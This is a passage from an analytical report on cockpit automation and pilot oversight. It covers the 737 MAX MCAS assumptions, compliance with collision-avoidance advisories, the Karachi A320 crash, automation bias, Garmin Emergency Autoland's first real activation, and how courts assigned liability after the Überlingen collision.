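Training is a better answer, because it lets a pilot make part of the decision beforehand. Decision height already works this way, since it leaves the crew only one fact to check at 200 feet. A crew could likewise agree to abandon any approach on which the camera guidance and satellite positioning differ by more than a set amount, without needing to know which is wrong. This requires a second source that does not share the first one's weaknesses, because without one, training can only teach pilots to be suspicious in general.

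The remaining option is to make the response mandatory, as with resolution advisories. Whether this is wise depends on how often the instruction is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the chance that an instruction is right, *I* the harm from ignoring a right one and *F* the harm from following a wrong one. Always obeying does less harm on average than always ignoring when *p* × *I* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *I*).

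If a needless climb does a thousandth of the harm of hitting a hill, crews should obey "pull up" as long as more than about one warning in 1,000 is real. In the earlier example, just under 1% of alerts were real, which is well above that threshold, so crews should obey. For guidance that steers the aircraft towards the ground, following a wrong instruction can be as deadly as ignoring a right one. Pilots should then follow the guidance only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and on a clear day a pilot who disagrees with the display is probably right. A duty to follow camera guidance would therefore be a mistake. A duty to go around when a trained monitor commands it could be sensible, if false commands are rare enough that the extra approaches add no more risk than the go-arounds remove.

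Mandatory responses also change who can fairly be held accountable. A pilot who must obey a warning cannot reasonably answer for the result, so responsibility shifts towards whoever designed the system, approved it and wrote the rule. EASA already applies a similar principle to the AI tools that aviation organisations use on the ground. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it must be qualified if people rely on it unchecked in safety-related work. In the cockpit, this would mean that a system whose output the pilot has no time to check must be approved as though nobody were checking it. Balduzzi and colleagues' two sets of ratings show the size of the difference, with level C for guidance that a pilot can verify and level A for an aircraft that lands itself.

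The formal power to override is therefore poor evidence of safety, although pilots at Level 2 still have some control. They choose whether to use the system, they can set conditions in advance, and they can usually go around without working out what is wrong. But in a landing with no outside view and no second source, a manufacturer should get no credit for the pilot's supervision, and EASA's claim that accountability is the same as today would be hard to defend.

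## Do pilots respond to warnings as designers assume?

Balduzzi and colleagues rated undetected wrong guidance on a camera display as a major rather than catastrophic failure because they assumed that the pilot would notice it. Safety assessments contain many such assumptions, and few people check them. The best-documented case of one failing is the Boeing 737 MAX. The system at fault went through the same kind of assessment, though it had nothing to do with obstacles or landing.

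### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the plane flew at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down whenever a sensor reported such an angle. One faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still reported a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

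Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a major failure, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing expected pilots to recognise the movement, counter it without unusual skill or strength, and if necessary follow a memorised procedure that ends with switching off the electric trim (the motor that moves the tail). The FAA guidance that Boeing used assumed "immediate action" but gave no number of seconds. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that Boeing assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, and that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

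Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail and nothing else. In the real failures, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Three crews faced this combination, and each responded differently:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements and switched off the electric trim. They switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and finished the flight by hand.
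- On the same aircraft's next flight, the crew countered more than 20 movements but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew did switch off the trim, as the FAA had instructed after the first crash. The nose was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling. The data suggest that the trim was later back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people died.

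Under the permitted failure rates, the "major" rating required these pilots to respond correctly almost every time. A major failure may happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. If a failure occurs at the maximum rate permitted for "major" and mishandling it kills everyone on board, the design is acceptable only if crews mishandle it no more than once in 10,000 times. If mishandling it is only hazardous, the limit is once in 100 times.

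Nobody had shown that crews were this reliable. The NTSB notes that a joint FAA and industry study found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots, and require systems that help crews see which action to take first.

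The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 barred the FAA, after a two-year grace period, from approving airliners whose alerting systems do not help the crew prioritise. Congress later exempted two late versions of the MAX, provided that Boeing made other safety improvements. In 2024 the FAA replaced the 1988 guidance on safety assessments that Boeing had followed. Manufacturers can still rely on the crew's response in their safety assessments, and it is hard to see how anyone could certify a cockpit otherwise. The useful reform is to make them test that response under realistic conditions.

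### How often crews follow a resolution advisory

Pilots' responses are easiest to check for resolution advisories, because pilots have a strict duty to obey them and the aircraft's transponder reports each one to the ground. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, since shorter ones give the pilot little chance to respond.

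The result depends on how "following" a warning is defined. If an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when the crew hear "climb", a pilot who reacts in the standard five seconds and pulls up with the standard quarter of a g will be climbing at about 450 feet per minute eight seconds after the warning. The stricter of the two scoring methods requires at least 1,200, so this textbook response would fail. The other method calculates the achievable climb rate and subtracts 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data, so anything above about 150 would pass.

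Drozdowski and Michalski's shorter article on the study, *What's Going On Up There?*, reports that crews followed 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases the crew did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. The results were markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews still flew almost a third incorrectly. Slowness therefore explains part of the problem, but not the opposite responses, which reached 22% for some "climb" and "descend" advisories, according to FlightGlobal. Compliance with those two instructions never exceeded 30%, even with the 12-second margin.

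These numbers are far from one failure in 100, although they are not collision rates. Many advisories occur in encounters that would have ended safely anyway, and a weak response is better than none. But Michalski and Drozdowski also found that the aircraft passed further apart vertically when crews followed the advisory correctly than when they did not. In 84% of the encounters only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so the other crew had no advisory to follow that could make up for a mistake.

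Airline crews complied better than cargo, business and military crews. The study did not examine why crews did not comply, but lack of practice is a plausible reason. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that crews train for the more demanding advisories, which take the aircraft through the other's altitude, only around 30% of the time.

Some crews could not have received a resolution advisory. Over 14 days, 696 of about 122,000 airline flights spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes with the system set to give only traffic advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The mistake is easy to miss because the display still shows the surrounding traffic.

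### Karachi, 22 May 2020

The crew of a Pakistan International Airlines Airbus A320 continued their approach to Karachi despite receiving nearly every warning the aircraft could give. AAIB Pakistan's *Accident of Pakistan International Airlines Flight PIA 8303* (2023) reconstructs the approach from the flight recorders.

About 15 nautical miles out, the aircraft was at about 9,200 feet, when a normal slope would have put it at 4,700. The controller offered the crew a circle to lose height, which they declined, and then twice instructed them to turn away. They replied that they were comfortable and established on the approach. They had already lowered the wheels, and the autopilot was pitching the nose down steeply to reach the slope from above.

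| Seconds before hitting the runway | Approximate height | Alerts | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 3,000 feet | A repeating chime warns that the aircraft is too fast for its flaps; the autopilot disconnects a second later, but the chime has priority over its sound | No spoken acknowledgement |
| 96 | 2,200 feet | "Sink rate", then "pull up" twice | The first officer raises the nose but continues the approach |
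| 91 | 1,700 feet | Overspeed chime | One of the pilots, most probably the first officer, retracts the wheels without saying so |
| 55 | 1,100 feet | Overspeed chime | The first officer suggests circling; the captain refuses and takes the controls |
| 40 | 750 feet | A message and a red arrow show that the wheels are not down; the overspeed chime continues | No comment |
| 37 | Not stated | Same | The captain says "Cancel it", and the crew silence the chime |
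| 34 | 500 feet | The same chime starts again, now for the wheels | They silence it again four seconds later |
| 33 to 12 | 500 to 24 feet | 13 voice alerts: ten "too low, terrain", one "sink rate" and two "pull up" | The approach continues |
| 0 | 0 | | Both engines scrape along the runway |

The crew took off again, but the engines had lost their oil and failed one after the other. The aircraft crashed into a residential area, killing 97 of the 99 people on board. *A320, vicinity Karachi Pakistan, 2020* records one more death on the ground.

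AAIB Pakistan attributes the accident mainly to the crew's disregard of procedures and of the controller, and to the controllers' failure to tell the crew that they had touched down without the landing gear down. That seems right, since a climb after any of the four "pull up" warnings would have prevented the accident. But the alerts were also less informative than their number suggests. The overspeed and landing gear warnings used the same chime, so a captain who already knew he was too fast could easily mistake the gear warning for the overspeed warning. The aircraft also had a voice alert, "too low, gear", that would have named the problem, but it sounds only below 190 knots. The aircraft was flying faster than that, so the crew heard terrain warnings instead while they were approaching a runway.

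The captain had also been ignoring alerts for a year. His flights in that time included high, fast approaches and ground-proximity warnings, and he had continued several unstable approaches without once going around. The airline was analysing the recorded data of less than 5% of its flights and did not act on the pattern. He probably learned from each uneventful landing that the warnings did not matter.

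### Alarms that busy pilots do not hear

The captain at Karachi must have heard the chime, because he ordered someone to cancel it. Other pilots do not notice an alarm, even when it is loud and they have normal hearing. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness, and it happens when a demanding task, usually a visual one, takes up all of a person's attention.

In one simulator experiment, 14 pilots flew landings. On the critical landing they met windshear, a sudden change of wind, and an alarm sounded for the landing gear. Eight did not mention the alarm when researchers questioned them afterwards, and seven of those eight also failed to go around. *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* describes a larger test with 28 private and other general aviation pilots. Its premise is that investigators usually assume a pilot who missed an alarm chose to ignore it, when the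 pilot may never have noticed it.

Discipline and stricter rules might help a pilot who hears a warning and carries on, but they can't help one who doesn't hear it. Changing the sound might help that pilot. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tested harsher-sounding alarms under heavy workload and, as its title indicates, found that they helped. *Busy and confused?* examined a related problem, the number of different sounds in a cockpit. Its 60 participants did a simulated aviation task at several levels of difficulty while listening for one, two or three kinds of tone. If a greater variety of sounds makes people miss alerts, then giving every hazard its own sound, the obvious lesson from Karachi, would also cause missed alerts. Spoken words are probably the better way to tell hazards apart.

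### When pilots trust the machine too much

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, they act on wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

In a classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students watched gauges during a simplified flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the gauges showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

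Professional pilots did little better than students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulated modern cockpit and found that they missed about 55% of the automation's silent failures, such as a new altitude that had not loaded correctly. When a false engine fire message appeared while the other engine indications were normal, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting indications that had not been there. In follow-up work, adding a second crew member did not reduce the errors, which weakens the case for relying on two pilots to check a display.

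One explanation for why pilots disregard "pull up" but obey a false fire message is that people tend to do whatever fits their plan. At Karachi, obeying the warning meant abandoning a landing that the captain was determined to make. In the fire experiment, the message called for a drill that every airline pilot has practised, and checking it took extra effort. If so, wrong guidance from a landing camera is dangerous because it shows a pilot who wants to land how to do it. However, none of these experiments tested landing guidance. A clear view of the runway is a much stronger check than an engine gauge, so the error rates for a daytime display should be lower, though by an unknown amount.

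### Trials of AI advice

Recent trials of AI in the cockpit have mostly tested other kinds of help. The best-designed is probably the one by Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School, which FlightGlobal describes. Its iPad assistant searches manuals and checklists so that a crew with an unfamiliar fault can get guidance in seconds. Twenty-four student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 through test scenarios with and without the assistant, and the researchers used a simulator for cascading failures too dangerous to try in the air. They measured workload, decisions and the ability to diagnose ambiguous faults. When FlightGlobal wrote, the researchers were still analysing the results and planned to publish them in an academic paper.

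The trial could show whether such advice saves time and, if some of the advice was wrong, whether pilots accepted it anyway. But student test pilots are practised at spotting faults, so an airline crew at the end of a long day would probably catch fewer.

MIT's Air-Guardian takes the opposite approach and monitors the pilot, tracking their eyes and stepping in when their attention wavers. A Forbes article, summarised in MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond*, reports that it lowered flight risk and made navigation more successful in tests, but the summary gives no numbers. Navigation is also a different task from reacting to an obstacle.

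Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* describes LOKI, a four-year project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Its pilot assistant recommends diversion airports and alternative routes when time is short. Pilots wanted to know why the system recommended something and what its limits were, so that they could check it against their own experience. That is reasonable for a diversion, when they have minutes to decide, but an explanation is little use in the last seconds of a landing.

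None of the three trials tested obstacle warnings or landing guidance, and none compared go-around advice with and without an explanation. Researchers could run such an experiment cheaply. Crews would fly simulated approaches with a camera display that is occasionally wrong, and only some crews would see a runway outline over the picture. The researchers would then count how many approaches each group continued.

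### What aviation professionals think

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey on the ethics of AI in which 231 people rated eight scenarios from 1 to 7. One scenario describes a hypothetical landing assistant, trained on earlier flights, that monitors the approach. If a go-around looks necessary, the assistant sounds a warning and starts the manoeuvre by itself, and the pilot can override it.

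| Question about the go-around assistant | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Average out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 59.6% | 16.2% | 24.2% | 4.63 |
| Trust that it is at least as safe as manual flying | 59.0% | 15.0% | 26.0% | 4.50 |
| Acceptance of its taking over | 50.0% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 4.27 |

More people trusted the assistant than would accept it, which suggests that the objections are not only about accuracy. People who rejected it most often said they wanted human oversight, and many worried about who would be responsible for a mistake. One respondent pointed out that a pilot may sensibly continue an approach after exceeding a single limit, so the assistant would cause more go-arounds. This is a fair point, but the Karachi crash shows how dangerous continuing can be.

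Of the eight scenarios, respondents were least comfortable with an AI system that takes over an air traffic controller's role, giving it an average comfort rating of 3.62. They rated it low because they were convinced that without practice they would lose their competence and be unable to recover manually if the technology failed. Pilots probably feel the same way, but the figure does not measure that. Pilots' associations share the concern. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) calls for training that preserves core piloting skills and for "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches a system's reliability.

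The survey ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024. Respondents chose to take part, and about three-quarters worked directly with AI systems, so they do not represent pilots in general. The two-thirds figure for people who rejected at least one scenario is uncertain, because Berlenga also counts 171 out of 231, or 74%. The survey also measures opinions, and the automation bias experiments suggest that people who say they distrust a machine may still follow it.

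### Better alerts and better tests

Much of this evidence comes from simulators, and critics usually object that these overstate pilots' alertness. Volunteers know that something will go wrong in the next hour, whereas an airline pilot may fly for years without a real "pull up" warning. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots in an experiment fully complied with advisories in 68% of runs. The radar study's figure of 38% is much lower. The two studies measured compliance differently, but the gap is consistent with the critics' objection. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* reports that pilots also missed alarms in an experiment in real flight.

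The objection therefore strengthens the case against relying on pilots. If alert volunteers miss half the failures, tired crews are unlikely to do better. But it is a serious problem for a manufacturer that wants to use good simulator results as proof. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 crews would all have to respond correctly to demonstrate a failure rate no higher than 1%, and 30,000 crews to demonstrate one no higher than 1 in 10,000. Testing 300 crews is expensive but possible. Nobody will test 30,000, so no manufacturer should rate a failure as major if a crew's mistake would turn it into a fatal crash, unless something besides the crew could also prevent the crash.

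Tests should include every alert that the underlying fault would set off, as the NTSB recommended. They should also involve ordinary airline pilots as well as test pilots, a suggestion that HeraldNet reported at the time. The pilots should not expect the test, which could come in the middle of a routine training session on something else. For a landing camera, testers would let the display drift towards the wrong runway without telling the crew that the display is under test.

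Pritchett and Fleming found their training programme effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Airlines can also use recorded flight data to see who responded late to an advisory or continued an unstable approach. These data come from pilots who were not expecting a test. Since July 2020, a dedicated analyst at Pakistan International Airlines has examined nearly all the airline's flights.

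Designers can also reduce the number of alerts or take over part of the response. Airbus offers one function that prevents some resolution advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps the crew fly the rest with the autopilot or its steering cues. This removes the slow and opposite reactions seen in the radar data, if the automation handles every case. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for climbs through the other aircraft's altitude.

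## What happens when the machine lands the aircraft and the crew is awake?

Emergency Autoland, made by the American avionics company Garmin, takes over the entire flight. Garmin designed it to work without anyone's help, for cases where the pilot has passed out. In its first real emergency, in December 2025, however, the two pilots were conscious and watched it land.

The idea for Garmin Autoland goes back to 1999, when a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. Its two pilots stopped answering controllers nearly four hours before the jet crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, Garmin began planning the system in about 2011 and made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016. The FAA approved it in 2020. By October 2026 it was on more than 2,500 aircraft, from piston singles to twin-engine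 jets, and only one real activation had been recorded (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

### From the button to the stopped aircraft

Anyone on board can start the system by pressing a guarded button, and it can also start by itself in three situations. The timings below are for the King Air 200, a twin-engine turboprop, and come from King Air Magazine's *First Impression*.

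- **The pilot stops doing anything.** After 20 minutes without a button press, a message appears. A minute later it turns amber and a chime sounds, and 30 seconds after that the system takes over.
- **The aircraft flies erratically.** The autopilot levels the wings, and the system takes over if the pilot still does not respond.
- **The cabin loses pressure.** If this happens above 20,000 feet, the autopilot turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet, where the air is thicker. If the crew do nothing for one minute after levelling off, the landing sequence begins.

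A pilot can cancel the sequence at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel.

Once active, the system sends a distress code and a Mayday call and normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. Meanwhile, it looks for airports that have a published satellite approach and are within 200 nautical miles, or within fuel range if that is less. It chooses among them by comparing runway length, wind, weather, terrain and whether there is a control tower. It usually avoids military airfields and the busiest airports.

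The system chooses an airport by rules and contains no trained model. Each factor has a weight, as Twin & Turbine (2023) explains, and the system picks the airport with the highest total. In an example with invented numbers, a long runway adds 40 points, a light wind 30 and a tower 10, and every ten miles of distance subtracts 5. An airport 20 miles away with a tower, a light wind and a short runway scores 30. One 60 miles away with all three advantages scores 50, so the system chooses it. An engineer who dislikes the result can see that the runway decided it and can change its weight.

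The route stays at least 1,000 feet above terrain and obstacles, and the aircraft circles down if it is too high to start the approach. On the King Air, the system extends the flaps in stages as the speed falls and lowers the wheels below 160 knots. At 45 feet it closes the throttles and raises the nose to soften the touchdown, with the rudder and ailerons correcting for any crosswind. Satellite positioning keeps the aircraft on the centreline while the brakes stop it, and then the system shuts down the engines. Widespread jamming could prevent a landing, because an aircraft that loses the satellite signal in flight continues straight ahead without trying to land until the signal returns, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.

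A synthetic voice announces "pilot incapacitation", along with the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the minutes remaining. It repeats this every five minutes on the emergency frequency and, within 12 miles of the airport, more often on the tower's frequency. Passengers can also talk to controllers, but only on the emergency frequency.

The system does not detect other aircraft, follow resolution advisories or obey controllers, and it may land against the direction of other traffic. It cannot go around, so it will land even if a truck is on the runway. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists most of these limits and adds that older software versions might select a closed runway.

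Everyone else must therefore know what is coming and get out of the way. The international federation of air traffic controllers, IFATCA, warned in *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026) that air traffic management was still not well informed about such systems.

### Why regulators accepted less than for airliners

The automatic landings that airliners make in fog must meet a much stricter standard, Category III, which covers approaches with a decision height below 100 feet or none at all. The main difficulty is a fault in the last few seconds. If an airliner has two autopilots and they disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which, so the safe response is to disconnect both. At 50 feet that leaves the pilots about four seconds to land by hand or climb away. With three autopilots, the two that agree can override the third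 and finish the landing.

| | Airliner landing in fog (Category III) | Garmin Emergency Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Routine flights, with a crew supervising | Emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly |
| Equipment on board | Two or three autopilots, radio altimeters and navigation receivers | Less redundancy; Garmin has not said how much less |
| Equipment at the airport | Instrument landing system or similar, qualified for low visibility | None beyond a published satellite approach |
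| Permitted catastrophic failures | One in a billion flight hours | Looser, but unpublished |
| Blocked runway | The crew go around | The aircraft lands anyway |

Garmin told The Air Current that applying the full airliner requirements would have made the system impractical for the small aircraft it was meant for. It argued that once the only pilot collapses, the chance of a safe outcome is already very low. The FAA and EASA broadly agreed, but neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements were relaxed.

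Simple arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose a pilot has a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year, or about one in a million in any given hour. If the pilot is alone and has no other help, nearly every such event is fatal. A system that crashes on one landing in 100 would cut the rate of these accidents to about one in 100 million hours. If pilots used the same system for an ordinary landing every hour, it would crash about once in 100 hours. The real system is presumably far more reliable, but its approval still depends on its being used rarely.

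The flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation" and prohibits it in normal operations. John Franklin of EASA likewise advises in *Emergency Autoland* (2021) that a pilot who is fully capable of landing should not use it.

### Colorado, 20 December 2025

A 1984 King Air B200 made the first real emergency landing with the system, which its owner had added in February 2025. On 20 December it left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. It rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the emergency descent and landing functions then engaged automatically.

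AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that the system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, which was also the planned destination. A synthetic voice announced on the tower's frequency that the aircraft was two miles south of the airport with an incapacitated pilot and expected to land in 19 minutes. The aircraft flew a wide circle before lining up with the runway.

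Nobody on the ground knew for sure what was happening in the cockpit. Ryan Barstad, another pilot in the area, heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say they had lost pressure. The tower controller treated the King Air as if it had no radio, cleared it to land on any runway in case its pilots were listening, and closed the airport to other traffic. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives these exchanges in full. The aircraft landed at 2:19 p.m., stopped on the runway and flew on to Oklahoma City the next day.

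The first news reports repeated the automated message and said the system had rescued an incapacitated pilot. Buffalo River Aviation's chief executive, Chris Townsley, corrected them. He said the pilots had decided to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, they did not know why the pressure had failed, and the system was "all-or-nothing". He said they monitored it throughout and were ready to take over, and he cited the captain's authority to depart from the rules in an emergency.

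This account comes from a company with an interest in defending its crew, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its article. But the radio call Barstad heard supports the part about the pressure and the masks. The system's design also partly supports the claim that the crew made a choice. After a loss of pressure, the system starts the landing sequence only if the crew do nothing for a minute, so two conscious pilots must have let it start, either on purpose or because they were busy with something else.

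### What the crew could and could not know

Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster who was flying nearby, recorded one of the King Air's pilots saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else replied that they would have to cancel the landing sequence to change frequency. Garmin had locked the controls to keep frightened passengers from touching important switches, and the lock also kept the two pilots from telling the tower that they were awake. They could have cancelled the sequence and gone back to the ordinary autopilot, but then they would have had to choose an airport, plan the descent and brief an approach themselves while wearing masks.

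Leaving the system on is safer if the chance that it fails and the crew miss the failure is lower than the chance that they would crash without it. If it fails on one landing in 100 and the crew catch nine failures out of ten, the combined risk is one in 1,000. A crew with a healthy aircraft in good weather do far better than that, but a crew in icing cloud, with an unexplained fault and possibly some effect from thin air, might not. The crew's decision to leave it on seems defensible, although these numbers are invented and nobody outside Garmin and the regulators can supply real ones.

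Pilots are more likely to catch a failure if they know how the system behaves, but the documents gave them little detail. According to The Air Current, the manual supplement describes the system only in outline and does not mention that it cannot go around. Pilots who expected the aircraft to climb away from a blocked runway would lose several seconds before realising that it was going to land. The British safety notice had published this limitation 14 months earlier, but a crew based in Arkansas had little reason to read it. The system also leaves propeller heat off, as King Air Magazine (2023) points out, which matters in icing. A pilot who knew this could turn it on, so an informed crew would have made the automatic landing safer. It is unclear whether any operator formally trains pilots for automatic landings in which they remain awake.

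A harsher reader comment on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* claimed that the aircraft spent about ten minutes at 18,000 feet crossing the mountains, when lower ground lay to the west and a capable crew could have descended sooner. The reader suggested that fear and poor training might have incapacitated the pilots as much as a lack of oxygen would. That is speculation, and the altitudes would need to be confirmed from other evidence. But the comment raises a fair question about whether two pilots who are "ready to take over" will recognise when to do so, since crews have a poor record of noticing silent automation failures.

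The FAA confirmed that it was investigating, and the NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate. Neither appears to have published findings by early December 2026. Garmin told The Air Current that it would learn from those involved where it could improve the system. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), Garmin said in June that it was still learning from the event and that the system had "performed as expected". Garmin does not seem to have announced any resulting change.

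A small change, a button for pilots to confirm that they are awake, would help a great deal. It could unlock the radios and replace "pilot incapacitation" with a message that the crew are monitoring. Garmin would have to make sure that a panicking passenger could not press it by mistake, and regulators would have to decide whether it would lead pilots to use the system more often than its approval allows.

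### Should anyone stay in the loop?

Anna Dietrich, a consultant on certification and autonomy, argues that automating every task within a function is generally safer than sharing the tasks with a pilot, because it removes the errors people make when they work with a machine. Pilots may misunderstand which mode an autopilot is in, as probably happened before an Air Inter Airbus crashed in 1992, killing 87 people. Or the autopilot may disconnect when they have not been following the flight closely enough to take over. In modern engine controls, by contrast, a computer sets the fuel flow without sharing the task, and does so more consistently than a pilot could.

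The argument is strong for engines, where a few sensors supply nearly everything the computer needs. It is weaker for landing, because other people and vehicles use the same runway. In Colorado the system removed the handover inside the cockpit but left the controller to clear the airport for an aircraft that could not respond. That trade-off is worthwhile when it happens rarely, but it would not work at an airport where ten aircraft an hour did the same.

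Dietrich's argument also does not solve the problem of responsibility. A function is fully automated only if nobody is responsible for supervising it, but the pilot in command stays responsible for the flight. The Air Current expects that the pilots would have been blamed if the Colorado landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had the information needed to supervise the system.

Pilot unions want people to stay in control. Jason Ambrosi leads the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union with over 79,000 members. He says in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that the most important safety feature will always be "two well-trained and rested pilots". The union has jobs to protect, but that does not make it wrong, and its claim is better judged by what the second pilot contributes.

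An automatic landing system makes sense even in an aircraft with a full crew, partly because it protects against both pilots being incapacitated. Two pilots are very unlikely to collapse in the same hour from unrelated causes, but a single cause, most obviously loss of cabin pressure, can disable both, as it did on Payne Stewart's Learjet.

Using an automatic landing system to replace the second pilot is much harder to justify. If an airliner's only pilot had a one-in-a-million chance of incapacitation per hour, and the limit were one catastrophe in a billion hours, the system could fail in no more than one in 1,000 of these emergencies. It would also have to recognise every collapse promptly, and it would not do the second pilot's other job of noticing mistakes.

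EASA's research on reduced crews came to a similar conclusion. It examined a proposal to let one pilot rest during the cruise of a long flight while the other stayed at the controls alone. The study, published in 2025, found that with current cockpit designs nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as having two pilots on duty. The concerns included incapacitation, drowsiness, the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up, and the loss of cross-checking. The finding is limited to current cockpits and evidence, so a manufacturer with better equipment could reopen the question, but it would bear the burden of proof.

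The American company Merlin Labs is testing an automated flight system on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aircraft. The system uses a language model to interpret a controller's instructions and replies by radio in a synthetic voice. On CNN's demonstration flight, which used a mock controller, the test pilot said "Authorize" before the aircraft turned to a new course, and the system flew it to touchdown in a slight crosswind. Merlin has completed hundreds of test flights and has a US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring the technology to C-130 cargo aircraft. The company says passenger flights without pilots are still far away.

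Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, justifies the work by saying that human error causes 80% of aviation accidents. That figure covers only accidents, so it leaves out every flight on which a pilot corrected a fault, declined a bad instruction or went around. Those flights would show what an aircraft loses without a pilot. Mykel Kochenderfer, who researches autonomous systems at Stanford University, considers AI assistance promising because it can handle a wider range of unexpected situations than written rules, but he told CNN that the industry still has "a long way to go".

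Reliable Robotics is also using the Caravan for an autopilot that would stay engaged from taxi to landing. It plans to start with a pilot on board and later move that pilot to the ground, still as pilot in command. Because the system is for everyday use, the company cannot rely on Garmin's argument that the alternative to an automatic landing is almost certain death. It is designing the system to meet the small-aeroplane safety rules as well as the existing automatic landing standards.

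Brandon Suarez, a vice president at Reliable, told The Air Current that the company spends much of its time on the interface, and asks what information and capability a person needs before anyone can hold them accountable for the flight. Garmin could leave that question open because it assumed the pilot was unconscious. Reliable has to answer it for a pilot who may be hundreds of miles away, cannot look out of the window, and can override the system only while the data link works.

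## Who answers for an accident?

An accident raises four separate questions: what caused it, whether anyone should lose a licence, whether anyone committed a crime, and who pays the victims. Different bodies answer these questions using different tests, so their findings can seem to conflict even when none is wrong.

Investigators look for causes in order to prevent the next accident, and can name a pilot's action as a cause even if most pilots would have done the same. Licensing authorities ask whether someone is still fit to fly, and may act even when nobody was hurt. Prosecutors have to prove a crime, which after a fatal accident usually means negligence by a particular person. Civil courts decide who compensates the victims, and under strict liability a company may have to pay even if it was not careless. US law separates investigation from compensation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions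 on probable cause out of damages suits, although its investigators' factual findings can be used.

### Überlingen in the courts

The 2002 collision over Lake Constance is the best precedent because courts ruled on so many of those involved. The crew of a Tupolev followed a controller's instruction instead of the resolution advisory from their collision-avoidance system.

| Decision | Who had to answer | Result | View of the Tupolev's crew |
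|---|---|---|---|
| BFU report, 2004 | Nobody | Findings on cause only | Their manoeuvre was one of two immediate causes |
| Court in Konstanz, July 2006 | The German state | Liable to the Russian airline | Not the ground of the decision |
| Bülach District Court, September 2007 | Eight employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company | Four convicted, four acquitted | Not on trial |
| Court in Konstanz, September 2008 | Skyguide's insurer | No sharing of liability for pilot error | Any error was "completely insignificant" |
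| Barcelona court of first instance, March 2010 | Two makers of the collision avoidance system | Liable for an unclear manual | 20% of the responsibility |
| Barcelona appeal court, May 2012 | The same makers | Solely liable | Not at fault |
| Spanish Supreme Court, January 2015 | The same makers | Liable, with the Zurich control centre as a joint cause | Not at fault |

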